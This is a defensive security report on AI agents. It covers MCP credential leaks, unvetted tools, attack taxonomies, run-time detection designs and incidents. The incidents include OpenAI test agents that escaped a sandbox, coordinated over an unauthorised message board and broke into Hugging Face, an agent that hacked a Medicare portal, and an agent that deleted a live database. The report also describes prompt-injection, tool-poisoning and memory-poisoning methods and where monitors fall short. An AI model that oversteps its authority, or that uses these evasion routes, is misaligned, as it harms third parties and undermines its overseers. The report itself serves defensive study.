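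For *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), Astrix, a company that sells credential protection, surveyed more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers. It found that 88% of the servers need credentials, 53% rely on fixed keys or tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. It also found that 79% of the API keys reach the server through environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. The survey describes how programmers designed their servers and doesn't measure how many keys have leaked. A fixed key in a well-guarded store gives nobody extra access until someone steals it.

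Actual leaks are easier to find in public code. *Agent Authenticator* cites a 2026 survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 (about 9%) were valid. The same survey counted 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in 2025, so MCP files are a small part of a much older problem. The count may also miss some leaks specific to agents, because existing detectors look for secrets as strings in program code. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that an agent's secrets can also appear in plain-language instructions or in program output that the model then reads.

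To fix the fault, a developer has to move the secret into a dedicated store and revoke the old key. Deleting the key from the file isn't enough because someone may have already copied it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites earlier research in which many secrets leaked on GitHub still worked long after they were exposed. It also proposes keeping secrets out of everything the model reads by placing a vault between the model and the service. An attacker then can't get the model to reveal the key, but may still get it to make a harmful call.

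### Tools and skills that nobody has reviewed

A developer who connects an outside MCP server lets someone else's code and text influence the agent. The same is true of skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. An agent may have these tools and skills even though nobody decided it needs them. Microsoft finds that MCP tools are sometimes active by default, that makers copy them between agents, and that they remain after they are no longer needed.

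*Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner that reads the MCP configuration files of common coding tools and flags servers from unverified sources, access to too much of the disk, and servers that run outside a sandbox. It also reports when an agent has too many servers or their setup has changed from an earlier baseline. Reviewers can use these checks to decide where to look, but a server from a verified source may still have a bug.

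Padilla found such a bug in an apparently ordinary document-search server. It passed the search text straight into a database command, so a carefully worded search made the database return far more than it should have. The maintainer has since fixed the bug. Padilla tested 414 servers and filed 68 vulnerability reports in total. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed only 24 MCP flaws in the public vulnerability records up to February 2026, most of them critical or high-severity. A company that checks its servers only against those records will miss many flaws.

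*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reported high-severity findings in 5.2% of 31,132 skills collected from online marketplaces in December 2025, about two months after Claude Code introduced skills. The study left out 7,353 skills because their code was no longer available. If marketplaces had removed some of those for being malicious, the true share was higher.

The fix is to let agents connect only to tools on an approved list, and to review the list when a tool changes. Copilot Studio treats MCP servers as connectors that the IT department must allow. Reviewers should also remove unused tools, because each one adds code and text that someone has to keep checking.

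### Missing approvals and records

Many agents can ask a person for approval before they act, but people turn this off because the questions slow them down. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) cites usage statistics showing that about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users let their agent proceed without asking. Willison noted in 2026 that "auto mode" had become the default in Claude Code on several paid plans. Because such settings are common, a posture tool that flagged every automatic action would produce far too many findings. A more useful tool would flag particular actions that don't require approval, such as emailing an outsider or deleting a record.

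Software could also learn which permission questions to ask. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a user would let an agent see a piece of data. Its confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time, so about one in 18 was wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for a calendar entry, but hardly for the shop's customer database.

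Microsoft also flags agents that choose their own steps but have no written instructions. Such an agent is more likely to stray from its purpose or act on a hostile message. Missing instructions are worth fixing, but a missing approval step is more serious because a model can fail to follow its instructions.

Missing records make every other fault harder to deal with, though they don't give an agent more power. If the shop doesn't log tool calls, it can't tell which ticket caused a leak or which customers it has to warn. Even if it keeps a log, the log may be of little use when several agents share one login. The shop should record each call with the agent that made it and the ticket that prompted it.

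### Forgotten agents

Employees build agents for a project and then move on. Microsoft's queries look for published agents unused for 30 days, drafts unchanged for 30 days, and agents whose owners' accounts are disabled. An unused agent can still answer anyone who calls it, and its connections may still have the access they had when last needed. If its owner has left, nobody is responsible for noticing that the agent is still available.

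An agent that has been inactive for thirty days may still be needed. The shop might have one that only handles Christmas returns. Microsoft therefore recommends asking the owner first, then quarantining the agent to see whether anyone still needs it, and only then deleting it. An agent without an owner must be assigned a new owner or removed.

Padilla's repeated scans suggest that some of the worst servers stay online longest. Of 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 41.6% were gone three days later, but only 9 of the 41 rated critical were. Padilla thinks the dangerous ones support real work while many others are short-lived experiments, but that is a guess based on only 41 servers over three days. A server that disappears hasn't necessarily been fixed, because its owner can put the same code back online at a new address.

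### Settings that are dangerous only together

A reviewer who checks the support agent's abilities one at a time may approve them all, but researchers in the Supabase case exploited three in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison (2025) names this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

Willison argues that MCP makes the trifecta easy to create by accident because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. A vendor can fix a leak in its own product but can't control which other tools a user adds. GitHub's official MCP server, like Supabase's, combined all three parts of the trifecta by itself. It could read public issues, which anyone can write, read private code, and expose that code by proposing changes in public.

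Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

If a job needs all three properties, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer needs another reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, so an agent that can delete records but cannot send data out could break Meta's rule without having the lethal trifecta.

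The support agent has all three properties. The shop could remove any one of them, with different results.

| Property removed | Change at the shop | What happens to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent reads only messages from staff | The attacker's text never reaches the model, but neither do customers' tickets |
| B | The database login opens only the ticket writer's own orders | The model may obey the attacker but can't find anyone else's data |
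| C | The login becomes read-only and an employee approves every email | The model may collect the data but can't send it out unless the employee misses it |

Removing A would defeat the agent's purpose. Removing C requires both changes, because the attacker's account page is a second route for data to leave. It also takes up an employee's time on every ticket, and Meta warns that people may approve a request without reading it.

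Narrowing the database login is the best repair here because the agent then handles only the data of the person who wrote the ticket, so an attacker could steal only his own order history. A tool that only counts properties would still report all three, since the agent still handles private data. The repair depends on the shop knowing who wrote the ticket. If the contact form accepts any email address, an attacker can enter another customer's address and the agent will open that customer's orders. The shop should therefore make customers sign in before they write, or at least send replies only to the address already on the account.

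Meta presents the rule as a supplement to narrow permissions and says it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. An agent that follows the rule can still send customers nonsensical messages.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* measured how often the three abilities occur in MCP servers. The researchers collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from public listings. From the tools' descriptions, a language model picked out 5,666 that might fetch outside text, read private data or send data out. The researchers then ran these tools, with people checking the results, and confirmed that 1,062 had at least one of the abilities. Of the servers, 370 (27.2%) had at least one confirmed tool, but only two had all three abilities. The true shares may be higher, since about 30% of the servers needed outside accounts that the researchers could not easily obtain.

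Checking servers one at a time would therefore miss most of the danger. The researchers built ten combinations of popular tools, nine of which used tools from different servers, and planted malicious text where the agent would read it. They let the agent, the coding assistant Cursor, act without approval. Nine combinations leaked data at least once in ten attempts, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. In a further test with one combination, every attack failed against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but most succeeded against DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Switching an agent to a cheaper model may therefore make an existing combination much more dangerous, even if its permissions stay the same.

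## Which attacks and overreach should run-time detection catch?

An agent can do harm even when nobody has changed its settings, and run-time detection is meant to catch this as it happens. An outsider may redirect the agent through text or software it takes in, or the agent may exceed its authority with no outsider involved. Vendors often call both "threats", but the two cases leave different evidence and need different responses. The table shows one example of each at the shop, before anyone has narrowed the support agent's permissions.

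| | An outsider redirects the agent | The agent overreaches |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Asks for an "account check" that mails customers' addresses to an outside mailbox | An honest complaint about a double charge |
| Database query | A hundred customers' records | Orders with the same fault from forty other customers |
| Email | One, to the outside mailbox | Forty, each to the right customer, promising a refund |
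| Permissions | Allow every call | Allow every call |
| Evidence of trouble | Instructions in the ticket and an unknown recipient | Nobody asked the agent to contact other customers or approved the refunds |
| Response | Block the email, quarantine the ticket and look for similar ones | Stop the emails, decide whether to honour the promises and correct the agent's instructions |

Blocking the sender makes sense only in the left-hand case, because the customer with the honest complaint did nothing wrong.

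Malice is a poor way to tell attacks from overreach. A customer might innocently ask the agent to check whether her neighbours were overcharged too. Although she isn't an attacker, she has no authority over their accounts, and an agent that opened them would be following an outsider's instructions. A detector can't tell what she intended, but it can check who wrote the text that led to the query and whether that person may see the records.

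### Two lists of threats

In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the system Uber uses to monitor coding agents on employees' computers. To decide what the system should catch, they built a framework of attacks from public guidelines, published incidents, Uber's own records and conversations with specialists who test security by attacking systems. The framework has five tactics (the attacker's aims) and 17 techniques for achieving them.

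| Tactic | Attacker's aim | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access and execution | Gain control of the agent and run malicious actions | Insecure supply chain, indirect prompt injection, control-flow hijacking, code interpreter abuse, insecure output handling, tool rug pull |
| Permission abuse | Reach data beyond the legitimate scope | Exploitation of excessive tool permissions, agent identity spoofing |
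| Security control bypass | Evade detection and safeguards | Tool shadowing, tool hallucination manipulation, malicious agent collusion |
| Reasoning and data manipulation | Corrupt the agent's data or decisions | Unvetted MCP server connection, semantic data poisoning, long-term goal hijacking, temporal data attack |
| Operational impact | Disrupt a service by exhausting its resources | Agent-facilitated resource exhaustion, model-layer denial of service |

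Every tactic in the framework assumes an adversary, so overreach has no category of its own. Li and colleagues still tested for it. In some of their 42 "malicious" tasks, an agent breaks company policy without doing anything inherently malicious.

The framework also doesn't indicate how common each technique is. At Uber, leaks of credentials and other data occur relatively often, while the other kinds of attack are extremely rare. Most detections from a tool that covers all 17 techniques may therefore involve only one or two of them.

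Vendors more often refer to the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) published in December 2025. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, lists the categories, ASI01 to ASI10, as agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

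The OWASP list allows for overreach but doesn't separate it from attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, tool misuse (ASI02) can result from ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. The category can therefore include an honest employee's unclear prompt as well as an attacker's poisoned input. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes the same category in terms of manipulated prompts and control of privileges, without mentioning ambiguity. A buyer told that a product "covers ASI02" should ask whether it would catch the forty refund promises or only the malicious ticket.

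### How outsiders redirect an agent

Indirect prompt injection is the most familiar method. Li and colleagues reproduced Agent Flayer, an attack published by Zenity that closely resembles the malicious ticket at the shop. An attacker's email automatically creates a ticket containing hidden instructions in Jira, a program for tracking work. When a developer's coding agent processes the ticket, the agent follows them, reading credentials from files on the developer's computer and sending them to an outside server.

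The attack leaves a sequence of records: the developer's request, the ticket's text, the agent's access to the credentials, and the outgoing connection. Li and colleagues give an example of what to look for. A user asks for a summary of a ticket, but the agent reads login keys for other computers, which the task doesn't require, and then contacts a website.

The planted text is the most direct evidence of an injection, but it is unreliable by itself. A customer might well write "Please ignore my last message and cancel the order", even though it resembles the wording of many attacks. An attacker can also phrase an instruction as routine business, as with the shop's "account check". The calls the agent makes next are often better evidence. If it reads the customer's message and then cancels that customer's order, nothing is wrong.

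EchoLeak, a flaw disclosed in 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, shows why a detector can't rely on users making a mistake. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide from the security vendor Cycode, describes it as a "zero-click" leak, meaning that the victim doesn't have to open a link or run a file. The useful evidence is therefore what the assistant read and what left the organisation afterwards. OWASP uses EchoLeak as its example of goal hijack, in which hidden prompts turn such assistants into "silent exfiltration engines". The flaw is listed in the public register of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711, but a listing doesn't show that anyone used it against a real victim.

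An attacker can also place instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads before it chooses which tool to call, so the attack works even if no ticket contains malicious instructions. Suppose the shop adds an outside tool for tracking parcels, and its description includes an instruction to send the customer's full record with each request. Both the description and the resulting call are evidence of the attack, since the call contains a home address and order history when the tool needs only a parcel number.

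A poisoned tool description may also influence how the agent uses other tools, even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. The call log would then contain only trusted tools, used in strange ways. To find the cause, an analyst would need the list of tools and descriptions the agent received at the time. Uber's framework includes a related technique, tool shadowing, in which a malicious tool interferes with the agent's choice of a legitimate one.

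A tool that passed a careful review may still become dangerous later. In a "tool rug pull", the operator changes the tool after the customer has approved it. If the operator changes the tool's description, software can detect this by comparing the description with the approved version whenever the agent starts, without waiting for the next posture scan. If the operator changes only the code on an outside server, the description still matches. The shop might then notice that the tool requests new information or returns text meant to direct the agent. But if the parcel service starts copying the data it legitimately receives, a monitor at the shop can't detect it, because nothing changes there.

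Poisoned memory can separate an attack from its effect by weeks. Palo Alto Networks describes attackers planting false knowledge in an agent's memory or document store to influence later sessions or other agents. If the shop's agent kept notes about customers, a malicious ticket in March might lead it to record that one account has automatic approval for refunds. In May, the customer sends an ordinary complaint and the agent promises the refund. A detector that examines only the May session will find an ordinary ticket and the agent's own note. To connect the refund to the attack, the detector needs a record of which ticket led the agent to write that note.

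Malicious skills give attackers another route. In early 2026, attackers targeted ClawHub, the community registry of skills for OpenClaw. CrowdStrike's *AIDR* (2026) describes a supply-chain attack that silently stole data through agents that used a malicious skill. The post shows that the method works, but it doesn't give the number of affected agents or identify the stolen data, so readers can't tell from it how much damage the attack did.

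A malicious skill may leave little evidence in the agent's conversation. If the skill includes a script, the agent may run it with a single call, and the script can then read files and send them out by itself. Records of the files the script opened and the addresses it contacted are more useful for detecting this than the text of the user's prompt.

Attackers can also compromise the agent program. Cycode cites the case of Amazon Q, a coding assistant with more than 950,000 installations, which is the number potentially exposed rather than the number harmed. OWASP uses the incident as an example of tool misuse because the agent used legitimate tools destructively, though it could equally be classed as a supply-chain vulnerability. An analyst would need to record both the tampered program and the harmful calls, since removing the program wouldn't restore anything it had already deleted.

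Some attackers want to disrupt a service rather than steal from it. Someone might flood the shop with tickets that each cause the agent to repeat a long search, slowing the database and running up the model bill. The evidence would be an unusual number of calls per ticket or a sudden rise in cost, since no single query would look suspicious.

### What agents do without an attacker

The forty refund promises are an example of excessive scope, where an agent has a legitimate problem to solve but solves it for more people, or with more power, than anyone intended. A useful sign is the number of customer accounts the agent touches while handling one ticket. A high number isn't proof, since the same fault may have affected forty customers and a manager may have asked the agent to contact them.

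Overreach can also destroy data. Cycode reports that an agent from Replit, an online coding platform, deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes. A freeze may exist only as an instruction to staff, so if the agent's login still permits deletion, the database will carry out the command.

The support agent could cause a smaller version of this accident. Its database credential lets it change records, so it might "fix" the double charge by deleting one of the two entries. The customer's account would look correct, but the shop would lose the record it needs to refund her. An alert after the deletion would help the shop restore the entry from a backup, but only a check before the call could prevent the loss.

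Agents can also share data that nobody meant to release. CrowdStrike reports that its threat hunters, analysts who search customers' systems for signs of intrusion, saw an agent try to complete a data-sharing task by putting sensitive company files in a public repository. The agent was supposed to share files but chose the wrong destination, so a detector would need to know which files were sensitive and where the company allowed them to go.

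Uber found hundreds of credentials, in 26 categories, that had been inadvertently shared outside its network. Employees may have shared some of them by pasting passwords and keys into prompts, since Uber's remedy scans prompts before they reach the coding agent. A company has to replace an exposed credential whoever shared it, but it should count leaks by employees separately from leaks caused by an agent's decisions. Otherwise it may spend money on controlling agents when its staff need a safer way to supply credentials.

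CrowdStrike also says that agents now trigger "detection leads" at 2.5 times the rate of humans on the computers it monitors. A lead marks activity that deserves investigation but may be harmless. Agents may trigger more leads simply because they run more commands than people do. They also behave much like ordinary developer software, as Canale and Soulis showed with their Windows detector, so rules written for human users may flag a lot of normal work. CrowdStrike, which sells a product for this problem, gives no totals, doesn't say how many leads were real incidents, and doesn't separate attacks from overreach, so readers can't tell how much of the difference reflects real danger.

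### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in a sandbox without internet access. Some of them got out and searched online for the test's answers, which led them to Hugging Face.

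The agents in the Hugging Face incident had been assigned to exploit software, so a rule against all hacking would have flagged their authorised work too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists how they went beyond the task: they communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, gained access to the internet and entered other companies' systems.

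OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in the sandbox could use a shared login to fetch software packages from an internal server. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note on the server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. The login OpenAI had given them allowed them to write to the server, so they didn't have to exploit a flaw, but nobody had authorised them to use it to exchange messages.

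Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed activity on the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, after the package server failed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day through another flaw.

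Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring software, which looks for anomalies in its security records and uses a language model to sort them, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, the last of them after the security team had cut network access. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's live systems to 11–13 July.

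Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI investigated the tests because of an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. It found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the tests to the break-in on 20 July.

OpenAI took nine days from the first compromise of Hugging Face's live systems to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. The discovery came 23 days after the June alert and about eight weeks after the first sightings in May. The June alert had identified real unauthorised activity. The failure was people's later decision to let the run continue, which better detection software alone would not have changed.

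Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. Most of the evidence about May and June comes from OpenAI itself. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also analysed the incident, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7–13 July.

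The incident was an outside intrusion for Hugging Face and, for OpenAI, overreach by its own agents. Nobody at Hugging Face had authorised the agents to enter its systems, so its detector didn't need to know what task OpenAI had set. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The access was unauthorised whether or not he is right about that.

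The incident also makes the two cases harder to tell apart inside OpenAI. According to the company's technical report, messages from some agents caused others to deviate from their goals. The effect resembles prompt injection, but the text came from other agents in the same company, so a detector that treats only outside content as untrusted could miss it.

Elastic, which sells detection software, recommends looking for outcomes such as access to credential files, connections to unusual destinations, and attempts to remain on a machine. These signs are useful whether an attacker or another agent prompted the activity. They are less useful when an agent's job includes reading credentials, as deploying software may.

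The Hugging Face case is weak evidence about how often an ordinary business agent will do something similar. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test, and the model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype that it didn't intend to release. Many of the test's tasks also appeared impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In ordinary business use too, an agent that keeps failing at a task deserves closer monitoring than one that finishes quickly.

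### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent had already entered an Australian government website in June, though nobody knew it at the time. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes how the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June (19 June in Australia). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

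Unlike the ExploitGym agents, this agent had no hacking task. Anyone may read public statistics, and the agent had a legitimate reason to do so. It overreached when it bypassed the portal's restrictions. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing records of past training and evaluation runs, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It notified the Australian agency responsible 30 days after that, on 10 September, bringing the total delay to 84 days. The notice went to a public mailbox for reports of security flaws, where staff first saw it the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

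The Australian government had not itself detected the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Neither side's monitoring caught the breach as it happened, and OpenAI found it later only because it had kept searchable records. Searching records can show what an agent did and whom to warn, but it comes too late to prevent the access.

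The first notice was also incomplete. In its September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* quotes the company's statement from the end of that month that the model had run commands, written files and retrieved credentials, internal files and combined statistics. OpenAI's review still hadn't found any access to medical records. The change matters because an agency that believes its credentials are safe may not replace them.

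### What was the agent authorised to do?

Almost anyone would recognise that the Medicare agent acted without authorisation when it broke through a website's restrictions. Overreach at the shop is harder to define. The database allows the agent to read forty customers' orders, and the email tool allows it to write to each of them. A detector that checks only permissions will accept all of these calls. To recognise the overreach, it also needs a statement of what the agent was authorised to do.

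The original request to the agent can provide part of that statement. "Summarise this ticket" clearly doesn't include reading login keys. But many requests are broader. If an employee tells the support agent to "sort out the double charge", it's unclear whether that covers finding the cause. The agent might look at one other customer's order to check whether the payment system is at fault. A conscientious employee might do the same, but some shops would consider it a breach of privacy.

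OpenAI encountered a similar problem in training. Finding a shortcut is sometimes exactly what its developers want from an agent, which makes it hard to draw the boundary between resourcefulness and cheating. A detector has the same difficulty if its instructions say only that the agent should behave reasonably. The shop can make the judgement easier by writing more specific rules for each ticket:

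1. The agent may read only the account and orders of the customer who wrote the ticket.
2. It may send replies only to the address on that customer's account.
3. It may say that the shop will look into a refund, but may not promise one.
4. It may add a note to the ticket, but may not change or delete an order.

Under these rules, the agent overreaches when it opens the second customer's orders, before it has written to anyone. It breaks the same rule when the malicious ticket leads it to read a hundred customers' records. A good statement of the agent's authority can therefore help detect both cases, even if the detector doesn't recognise the attacker's text.

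Software can easily check whether an email address matches the one on the account, but the rule about refunds is harder to check because it depends on meaning. "We will refund you tomorrow" is a promise, and "We'll make this right" may sound like one to a customer even though it doesn't mention money. The shop has to decide how cautious to be, and the detector will still make mistakes in borderline cases.

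The rules must also specify whom they apply to. Li and colleagues stored Uber's policies in a structured form that records the risk, the affected roles and the conditions for enforcement. Roles matter because the same action may be legitimate for one person and forbidden for another. Some of the Uber detector's alerts were technically correct but described harmless activity, mostly by the company's own security testers. The testers were authorised to try to break into systems, but the same commands from a support agent would be a serious incident.

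Even a rule that seems too obvious to write down, such as a ban on breaking into other organisations' computers, needs a precise scope. In ExploitGym, agents had permission to exploit certain software inside the sandbox, so the rule had to name the permitted targets. Without that information, a monitor could have detected an exploit but not determined whether it was part of the test.

Detection also depends on the period that a rule covers. If the shop lets the agent read one customer's account at a time and the detector judges each query separately, the agent can read all forty accounts without triggering an alert. The limit has to apply to the whole ticket, so the detector must link each query to the ticket that prompted it and to earlier queries on that ticket.

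## How does AI detection and response watch, judge and stop an agent?

An AIDR tool has to collect records of what an agent does, judge whether the activity is allowed, and respond if it isn't. Its speed matters as much as its judgement, because it can prevent harm if it reaches a verdict before a tool call runs, but a verdict an hour later only helps staff investigate and limit the damage.

### Points of observation

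Vendors and researchers collect records at six main points, and none of them gives a complete account of what an agent did.

| Observation point | What it can record | What it misses | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Prompts, model replies and tool requests that pass through it | Traffic that takes another route, and what programs do on the machine | Yes |
| Code inside the application | Anything the developers send to the checker | Any step they forget to send | Yes |
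| Agent platform's own interface | A planned tool call, often with the conversation behind it | Agents on other platforms, and sometimes what the tool returns | Yes |
| Hooks | Prompts, tool inputs and tool results | Steps for which the agent program has no hook | Yes |
| Endpoint sensor | Processes, files and connections on a computer | Agents that run elsewhere, and the reason for an action | Yes, by stopping a program or cutting off the machine |
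| Logs | Whatever the agent or platform saved | Anything it didn't save | No, because the action is over |

An organisation can use a gateway to apply one policy to many agents. Li and colleagues considered this design for Uber but chose another. They argue that gateways require changes to the agent programs, can't handle streamed replies (which arrive a piece at a time), and receive a tool call without the prompt and reasoning that led to it. The streaming problem may depend on the product. CrowdStrike's *Collectors Overview* lists seven gateway products through which its software can block or redact prompts and replies, and mentions the streaming limit only for Kong.

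A proxy for MCP traffic is a narrower kind of gateway. CrowdStrike offers one that sits between an agent and its MCP servers, and it works even with desktop programs whose code the customer can't change. It checks tool descriptions, inputs and results, so it could catch a poisoned description. But it doesn't receive the user's prompt, so it can't check whether a call fits the user's request.

If the shop wrote the support agent itself, its developers could add code that sends each ticket, query and email to a checker and waits for an answer. Zenity's *AI Detection & Response* describes a service that checks home-built agents this way and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. The shop decides what to check, but if a developer later adds a refund tool without this code, refunds go unchecked.

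Copilot Studio has a ready-made interface for such checks. According to Microsoft (2026), its Defender software allows or blocks each tool call before it runs, and other companies can connect their own checkers. Microsoft says the agent sends the checker the user's message, the tool's definition and the exact inputs. It can also send recent conversation, earlier tool results and its explanation for choosing the tool. In Microsoft's example, an agent is about to email a customer at the right address, but with a stranger's address in the BCC field. The checker returns a decision that the agent should not send the email.

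A checker may not use everything it receives. According to CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the company's software analyses only the tool's name and inputs, although Copilot Studio also sends the conversation. The software could flag personal data in an outgoing email, but it couldn't compare the recipient with the customer who wrote the ticket. It also can't scan what a tool returns, because Copilot Studio calls the software only before the tool runs.

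Even a checker that used the whole conversation would have to track where each part came from. In Microsoft's example, an earlier lookup supplied the customer's address, while the BCC address appears nowhere else. But the shop's attacker writes his own address into the ticket, so a checker that only tested whether an address had appeared before would accept it. The checker has to trust the address on the account but not the one in the ticket.

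Hooks give a similar view inside coding agents. CrowdStrike's *Claude Code Collector* describes software that checks activity, and can block it, when the user submits a prompt and before and after a tool call. The software doesn't monitor the model's replies, its extended reasoning, the system prompt or the context of subagents, which are helper agents that the main one starts. Hooks are entries in a settings file, so a user who can edit the file can remove them. CrowdStrike therefore advises companies to put them in managed settings that only administrators can change.

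Software that reads logs is easier to install but slower. Zenity's main service collects activity from platforms such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise, usually within minutes, and needs nothing installed on employees' devices. It keeps details such as times and users for three months, but protects employees' privacy by not storing the text of messages. Investigators who need the text have to fetch it from the platform again, which works only while the platform still has it.

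### Four ways to reach a verdict

Fixed rules are the simplest method. Zenity lets a company list the internet domains its agents may send information to, and reports any message to another domain. This kind of rule suits an agent that writes only to business partners, but it would be useless for the support agent, because honest customers and attackers can both use Gmail. The shop needs a rule that compares the recipient with the address on the ticket writer's account.

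Rules can also cover a sequence of steps. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a design for monitoring agents at banks and elsewhere, uses finite-state machines, which track how far a pattern has progressed. In its example, a bank transfer starts a 60-second wait for a manager's approval, and the software reports a violation if none comes. The shop could start a similar rule when the agent opens a ticket. The software would record who wrote the ticket and report the first query about anyone else. Rules like this are fast and easy to explain, but somebody has to think of each one in advance.

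A classifier trained on examples of harmful and harmless text can score new text and recognise harmful wording that no rule lists. LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source guardrail, uses one to screen prompts. ALRPHFS, a research system, instead measures how closely an agent's behaviour resembles 301 stored attack patterns. Li and colleagues set it to treat a similarity of 0.8 or more as harmful and 0.5 or less as harmless, and to pass anything in between to a slower language model. If the shop sets its threshold low enough to catch a politely worded "account check", it will also stop some customers who really do want their accounts checked.

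A second language model can judge whether an agent's action makes sense. Zenity uses language models to catch rephrased attacks, connect several steps, and spot mismatches between what a user requested and what an agent did. These models run in the background to avoid delaying the user, so they can't stop the step they are judging.

The judge may also have to read the attacker's text, so an attacker may try to influence it the same way he influences the agent. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They keep model and prompt versions fixed and rerun known attacks before changing either. These precautions can show that an update has made the detector worse, but they don't stop a newly written ticket from misleading it.

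The remaining method compares an agent with its own past. Wang, Singhal and colleagues keep a separate baseline for each goal, since an agent that handles returns will behave differently from one that answers questions about delivery. To compare a session with its baseline, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the usual share of each type of action, Q is the share in the new session, and M is the average of the two, then

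JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

with each sum running over the types of action. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common.

Suppose the support agent normally reads one ticket, runs one query and sends one email. When it overreaches, it reads one ticket, finds all the affected orders with one query and sends 41 emails, one replying to the customer who complained and 40 making unrequested promises. The divergence is about 0.34, which may well stand out. But when the malicious ticket arrives, the agent reads one ticket, runs one query for a hundred customers' records and sends one email. Its mix of actions is normal, so the divergence is 0. To catch the attack, the baseline would also have to include the number of records each query returns.

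A new agent has no past behaviour to compare its actions with. Wang, Singhal and colleagues suggest borrowing a baseline from agents with similar goals, or starting with conservative thresholds. They tested their design only on activity records invented by a language model. CrowdStrike's product page for *Falcon Guardian* still lists behavioural baselines for agents as "coming soon".

### Uber's ADR

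ADR is the best-documented working system that combines several of these methods. Uber has run it on employees' MacBooks for more than ten months. It has reached over 7,200 computers and processes more than 10,000 agent sessions a day.

The records come from a small program, the ADR Sensor, that runs on each computer every hour. The coding agents Cursor, Cline and Claude Code already save their activity in local databases and files, and the sensor assembles the scattered entries into complete sessions. A session contains the employee's prompt, the agent's reasoning, and each tool call with its inputs and results. The sensor also records the configured MCP servers and installed software packages. One run takes about 0.18 seconds.

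With these records, an investigator can compare what the employee asked for with what the agent did. Ordinary endpoint software would record an opened file but not the request behind it. The agent's reasoning is also useful, but it is model-written text and may not show why the agent acted. The records can contain company secrets, so Uber removes credentials where possible and allows only security staff to access them. It keeps the records for 13 months.

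A language model then screens every session in a step called triage. Its prompt lists warning signs such as injection phrases, requests that touch credentials, privilege changes, and harmless steps that are risky in combination. The model clears only sessions that are clearly benign and forwards anything doubtful. In the published tests, GPT-4o did the triage.

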